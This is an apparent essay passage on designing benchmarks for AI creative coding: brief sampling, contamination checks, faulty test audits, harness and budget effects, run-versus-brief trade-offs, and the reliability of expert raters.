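Skill at the functional part of creative work probably correlates more strongly with general competence than skill at the part that depends on taste. Getting a collision to register or a button to save a form draws on the same skills as other programming, while choosing what to leave out of a chart may not. Originality could correlate even less, since the most capable models often repeat their own designs. These are guesses from scattered results, because the tests used different models, harnesses and judges.

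The automation rate on the freelance projects rose over the same months as scores on nearly every other benchmark. This shared progress can also make the relationship between them look stronger than it is, as it did with the pelican drawings.

### How far one success goes

A demonstration is stronger evidence when little else is known about the model, as the common-factor formula also shows. Suppose an agent builds a game that is 2 standard deviations better than the average model's, and games have a loading of 0.6. If nobody has tested the model on anything else, the best estimate of its general level rises to 1.2 standard deviations above average. But if dozens of benchmarks have already shown that the model is average, give or take 0.2 standard deviations, the same game raises the estimate by less than 0.1.

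The surprise must then come from the specific part. The model may be unusually good at games, the operator may have helped a lot, or the game may be the best of many runs. Leading models in 2026 have many benchmark results, so a brilliant game from one of them is mainly evidence about making games, where it can still reveal a new upper bound. It adds very little to what the benchmarks show about tax software, legal research or 3D rings.

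A stronger inference would need scores for the same configurations on both creative and other work. Researchers could run 20 models released within a few months of each other on sets of game briefs, design briefs and freelance projects, and have people judge the results. They could then estimate the loadings directly. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.54 would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.79, so they would need several such groups to establish much more than a positive correlation.

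A harder test would be for researchers to predict the share of freelance projects an agent will complete, using only its game scores and general index score, and to publish the prediction before running the projects. If predictions that included the game scores were no more accurate than those based on the index alone, the game scores would add no information about freelance work. Otherwise, the size of the improvement would show how much weight a creative success deserves.

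## What a controlled benchmark of creative coding would have to measure

Before researchers can decide how much weight a creative success deserves, they need creative scores they can trust. None of the tests of games, web pages or drawings described so far combines randomly sampled briefs, repeated runs, expert raters and a human comparison group. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) comes closest, but with a simpler task. It gave 14 models a canvas with part of a shape already on it and asked for the most original drawing that used the shape. Each model drew with tools for elements such as lines and circles, saw the canvas after each turn and decided when to stop. It worked from 30 starting shapes, five times each, and twelve people rated every drawing. A benchmark of creative coding could copy much of this design, though games and web pages take far longer to make and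 to judge.

### Choosing the briefs

Designers have to decide what work the scores should cover before they write any briefs. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78% defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Creative coding" is vague too, so a usable definition has to be narrower. It could cover games, web pages, illustrations and animations that run in a browser, that a member of the public might request, and that a skilled person could finish in a working day.

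The briefs should be a fair sample of that range. Only 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks chose any of their tasks at random, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. Relying on such data can bias the results in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that suit simple arithmetic, so scores on a benchmark that reuses its questions won't predict how a model handles harder numbers. A gallery of successful agent-built games would be a similarly poor source of briefs, because it leaves out the ideas that agents handle badly.

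Designers could instead collect 2,000 requests from people with no connection to AI companies, then remove duplicates and anything too large for a day's work. They could sort the rest into the four kinds of work and draw 25 briefs at random from each. If they drew all 100 briefs without sorting, a kind that makes up a tenth of the requests could easily get as few as 4 or as many as 16.

### Hidden briefs and sound tests

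Evaluators who test a model on its developer's servers send the developer every brief, so a brief is reliably secret only the first time they use it. The designers should therefore replace all 100 briefs each round. Once a round closes, they can publish its briefs and all the outputs.

They should also keep a second random sample of briefs unused. If later agents do much better on the published briefs than on the unused ones, the developers have probably trained on the published briefs or something very like them. Castillo's grid used the same idea to compare a famous prompt with its neighbours. *Measuring what Matters* cites evidence of this problem from a similar comparison, in which models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

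Secrecy doesn't help if the tests are faulty. Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI recommended it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1%.

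The audit found four main kinds of fault:

- Some tests demanded details of the code that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions.
- Some task descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced.
- Some tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass.
- Some descriptions pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, but the faulty tasks don't explain the whole rise in scores. If the engineers are right that 65.9% of the benchmark's tasks are sound, the best agent passed at most 35% of the sound tasks at the start and at least 70% by the end. The audit does undermine the 80.3% figure, because even an agent that passed every sound task would need another 14.4 points from broken ones to reach it. Lenient tests can't easily account for all of those points, since the engineers named insufficient checking as the main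 fault on only 9.4% of the tasks. Agents may have guessed some unstated requirements correctly or seen the original solutions in training.

Designers of a creative benchmark can look for such faults before the first scored run. They could ask three people to build from the same brief in different ways, then run the automated checks on all three versions and on a deliberately broken one. A check is too strict if it rejects a version that plainly works, and too lenient if it accepts the broken one.

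### Equal conditions and full records

A fair comparison also needs equal tools and budgets. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare leaderboard results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored 58.0% in the Claude Code harness and 79.8% in another harness, ForgeCode. Some of that gap may come from tuning a harness for this benchmark, and the researchers all work at Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents. But 22 points is enough to reverse most comparisons between leading models. Evaluators could run every model in one shared harness and again in its developer's own, and report both scores with the exact versions.

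Budgets are harder to equalise because providers charge different prices for the same amount of text. An equal spending limit is most useful to buyers, but evaluators should also record time and tokens because prices change quickly. In their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tests, Kapoor and colleagues found that one configuration cost nine times as much as another on the same web tasks ($1,577 against $171), though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. Testing only the highest effort setting could therefore waste money and underestimate some agents. Every agent should also have the same access to extra tools such as image and sound generators.

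Nobody should help an agent during a scored run. If the harness crashes, the evaluators should restart the run from the beginning and record the fault in a public log, as the reporting rules for single runs recommend. They should publish every output, including the failures. Nine of the 2,100 PainterBench runs ended with nothing added to the canvas, and the raters scored those too.

The human comparison group should work from the same briefs as the agents, for the same length of time. In PainterBench, raters gave the agents' drawings an average creativity score of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave 300 human drawings 0.41. But the human drawings came from an earlier study that used different starting shapes, so this is only a rough comparison. For the coding benchmark, a different professional could work on each brief without AI for up to eight hours, with the same limit for the agents.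 A second group of professionals who were free to use agents would show how much a skilled operator adds.

### How many briefs and how many runs

Suppose evaluators can run each agent only 100 times. They could use 100 briefs once each or 20 briefs five times each. The better choice depends on how much scores vary between briefs and between runs of the same brief.

If an agent's true average differs from brief to brief with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its runs on any one brief vary with a standard deviation of 15, the two variances are 400 and 225. Averaging over T briefs divides the first by T. Averaging over R runs of each brief divides the second by T × R, the total number of runs. The standard error, which is roughly how far the average would move if someone repeated the whole test with new briefs, is therefore

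standard error = √(400/T + 225/(T × R))

| Briefs | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.1 points |

The money is better spent on more briefs than on more runs of each brief. Even with unlimited runs, 20 briefs would leave a standard error of about 4.5 points, because extra runs don't reduce the error that comes from which briefs were chosen.

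The advantage is smaller when evaluators compare two agents on the same briefs, because a brief that is hard for both lowers both scores. If the agents share half of the variance between briefs, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points with 100 briefs and 4.9 with 20. If they share all of it, the standard error is 2.1 points with either design. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender found that the starting shape explained almost none of the variation in creativity ratings. Games and booking pages surely differ more than those shapes did, but a small pilot would show by how much.

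Results from only a few runs can be seriously misleading. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) describes a test of "caveman mode", which makes a model write as tersely as possible, on a task of speeding up some code. After two runs of each version, caveman mode appeared to cut the cost by 69%, but after 50 runs of each, the saving was 26%. On the same task, the results of a single configuration had a standard deviation of 0.075 between runs, larger than the gap between the averages of the best and worst GPT configurations.

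Luu also looked at a public coding benchmark with about 100 pass-or-fail tasks. The leading models either always passed or always failed most tasks, so the few remaining tasks decided the ranking. A wide scoring range and briefs that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current agents help avoid this problem.

Repeats are still necessary, because a single run per brief can't distinguish an erratic agent from a steady one that does consistently worse on some briefs. A reasonable compromise is to run all 100 briefs once, then run a random 20 of them four more times each. That makes 180 runs, or at most $4,500 per configuration with a limit of $25 a run. From the repeats, evaluators could estimate the 15-point variation between runs to within about 2.5 points. The share of briefs on which all five runs succeed would still be uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way, so evaluators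 who care mainly about reliability should repeat more of the briefs.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

A single score for creative coding would hide most of what users want to know. The benchmark should start with at least eight measures:

| Measure | What evaluators would record |
|---|---|
| Function | Share of the required behaviours that work |
| Usability | Whether new users can do what they came to do without help |
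| Appeal | Blind choices by members of the public after ten minutes of use |
| Fit to the brief | Rating by the person who made the request |
| Originality | Expert ratings, plus a search for close copies |
| Variety | Number of distinct ideas across five runs of a brief |
| Reliability | Share of briefs on which all five runs are acceptable |
| Cost | Money, tokens and time |

Combining separate scores too early means choosing weights that readers may not share. In PainterBench, raters scored each drawing for creativity and recognisability. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Muse Spark 1.3 on creativity, 0.68 to 0.59, but an equal-weight average of the two scores puts Muse Spark slightly ahead, 0.57 to 0.56. An average also lets an attractive design offset a serious functional fault.

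Variety needs its own measure, such as a count of distinct answers, which is used for text. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average creativity score, 0.81, although 36 of its 150 drawings included a snail. Raters judged each drawing separately, so the repetition didn't lower its score.

Separate scores may turn out to measure the same thing. In *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance*, a study of jazz improvisation, four judges rated creativity, appeal and technical skill. The average ratings for the three qualities correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, so the researchers merged them. That was reasonable because they had collected the ratings separately and checked how closely they matched, which they could not have done with a single rating of overall quality.

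### Expert raters and how well they agree

Psychologists who study human creativity also lack an answer key. Many of them use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. As Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, explain it, a work counts as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. Researchers have applied the method to collages, haiku and computer programs, among other things. It has a few basic rules:

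- Judges know the field well enough to have developed their own standards.
- They work alone, without training or a supplied definition of creativity.
- They compare the works with one another, not with the masterpieces of the field.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order.
- On a new kind of task, judges also rate technical quality and, where it applies, appeal, so that researchers can check whether "creative" simply means "well made" or "I like it".

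Evaluators should also hide who made each work. In one experiment, judges who had information about the artists' ages gave collages higher creativity ratings than judges who had none, whether or not the information was true. Knowing that an AI agent made a game could easily have a larger effect.

The standard formula for the reliability of the judges' average rating is

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

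where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two of them. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. In PainterBench, agreement between individual raters was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using that figure for r, twelve raters give 3/3.75, or 0.80, which is the reliability the researchers reported. Seven raters would just reach 0.70, and two would give 0.40.

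By the same formula, a large panel can make weak agreement look strong. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) describes a study in which 106 students rated about 200 poems with a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for ten expert poets. With only ten students, the reliability fell to 0.53. The implied correlation between two judges' ratings is about 0.33 for the poets and only about 0.10 for the students. Evaluators should therefore report the agreement between single judges, the reliability of the average, and the number of judges and their experience.

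Evaluators also need to distinguish consistency from absolute agreement. If one judge always scores two points higher than another, their scores are perfectly consistent but never agree. For *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts rated haiku with a consistency above 0.80 but an absolute agreement below 0.20, and the researchers discarded the ratings. Consistency is enough to rank agents if every judge rates every agent's version of a brief, but a claim that half of an agent's games are good enough to publish requires absolute agreement.

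It isn't clear how well experts would agree about creative software. In *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025), two experienced judges rated 30 projects from programming contests, and their agreement on novelty was only 0.18. If a larger panel agreed no better, it would take about 11 judges to reach a reliability of 0.70. Experts may agree more about design. In *Behavioral differentiation during the AIGC image generation waiting period*, expert agreement on the originality of design work was 0.67 for one judge and 0.91 for the average of five.

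The ratings would take a lot of time. Four agents and one human group, each responding to 100 briefs, would produce 500 works before the repeats. If seven judges spent 15 minutes on each work, the total would be 875 hours. Cseh and Jeffries know of no study that establishes how many works a judge can usefully compare at once. It would therefore be safest to give each judge a few briefs at a time, with all five versions of each.

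A benchmark should keep expert and public ratings separate. In *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, the experts barely agreed with one another about beauty, and their creativity ratings had little relation to those of the other groups. An average of expert and public ratings would not have reflected either group's taste.

### Open briefs and exact scoring

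Exact criteria are cheaper than expert panels and apply equally to every agent, but they usually require a detailed brief. 3D GameDev Arena fixes its rubric before any agent starts, which is fair because its long briefs set out the rules. Those briefs also leave agents less to invent. Developers can also use precise automatic checks as rewards in training. A one-line request leaves agents more freedom but gives evaluators little to check. Gorinova and colleagues regard specifying what a program should do, without prescribing how, as the central open problem in evaluating coding agents.

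A small change to a brief can alter what a test measures. In some runs, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender told GPT-5.6 Luna that a viewer had to be able to identify what it drew. Its average recognisability score rose from 0.35 to 0.52, close to the 0.53 for human drawings. The model could already draw recognisable things, so the original wording shows evaluators what the agent pursues by default, while the more precise wording shows them more about what it can do on request.

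Some qualities may also be hard to put into a written rubric. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho et al., 2026) uses one model to label texts according to an instruction, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and a second model to try to reconstruct the instruction from only the texts and labels. The paper tests whether the reconstructed instruction produces the same labels on new texts. It covers about 1,200 concepts and projects how the results would change with stronger models.

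The models handled surprise endings well, but seemed likely to keep failing to capture a comedian's "comic voice". People agreed at least moderately on 76% of the concepts the models struggled with. This suggests that a model judge with a written rubric will miss some qualities that human judges can recognise. The evidence comes from texts and rests partly on a projection, so it may not hold for games or future models.

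One compromise is to limit exact checks to conditions that any good solution should meet, which Gorinova and colleagues call invariants. For a relaxing game about trees, these might be that the game loads, every control works, and the player can stop and return without losing progress. Training an agent to pass such checks would mostly make its games better. A panel would still have to judge whatever the checks don't cover.

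Another option is to give judges examples instead of rules. In *Generative AI configurations across creative phases*, three experts scored artworks using rubrics and sample works after a practice session. In an experiment that Hennessey and colleagues describe, non-experts studied 16 drawings with experts' ratings attached, and their ratings of new drawings then correlated at 0.91 with the experts'. Using non-experts trained this way would make a panel considerably cheaper. But judges may learn to prefer works like the samples, which is a serious problem in a test of originality. Cseh and Jeffries also point out that training judges conflicts with the technique's reliance on their independent opinions.

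Evaluators could also write 20 of the 100 ideas at three levels of detail: one sentence, one paragraph and a full page of requirements. If an agent does well only with the full page, it can follow a design but has trouble producing one. This adds 40 runs per agent and directly measures how much the level of detail affects the results.

For most purposes, the best combination is probably a short list of invariants to test function, an untrained expert panel to judge originality, and public votes to measure appeal. A long, exact rubric is better when the user already knows what they want, as many paying clients do. Panel ratings, like public votes, are relative, so they may not reveal an improvement that all the agents share. Evaluators can correct for this by mixing about 20 unlabelled works from the previous round into each new set and measuring how far the new works outscore them.
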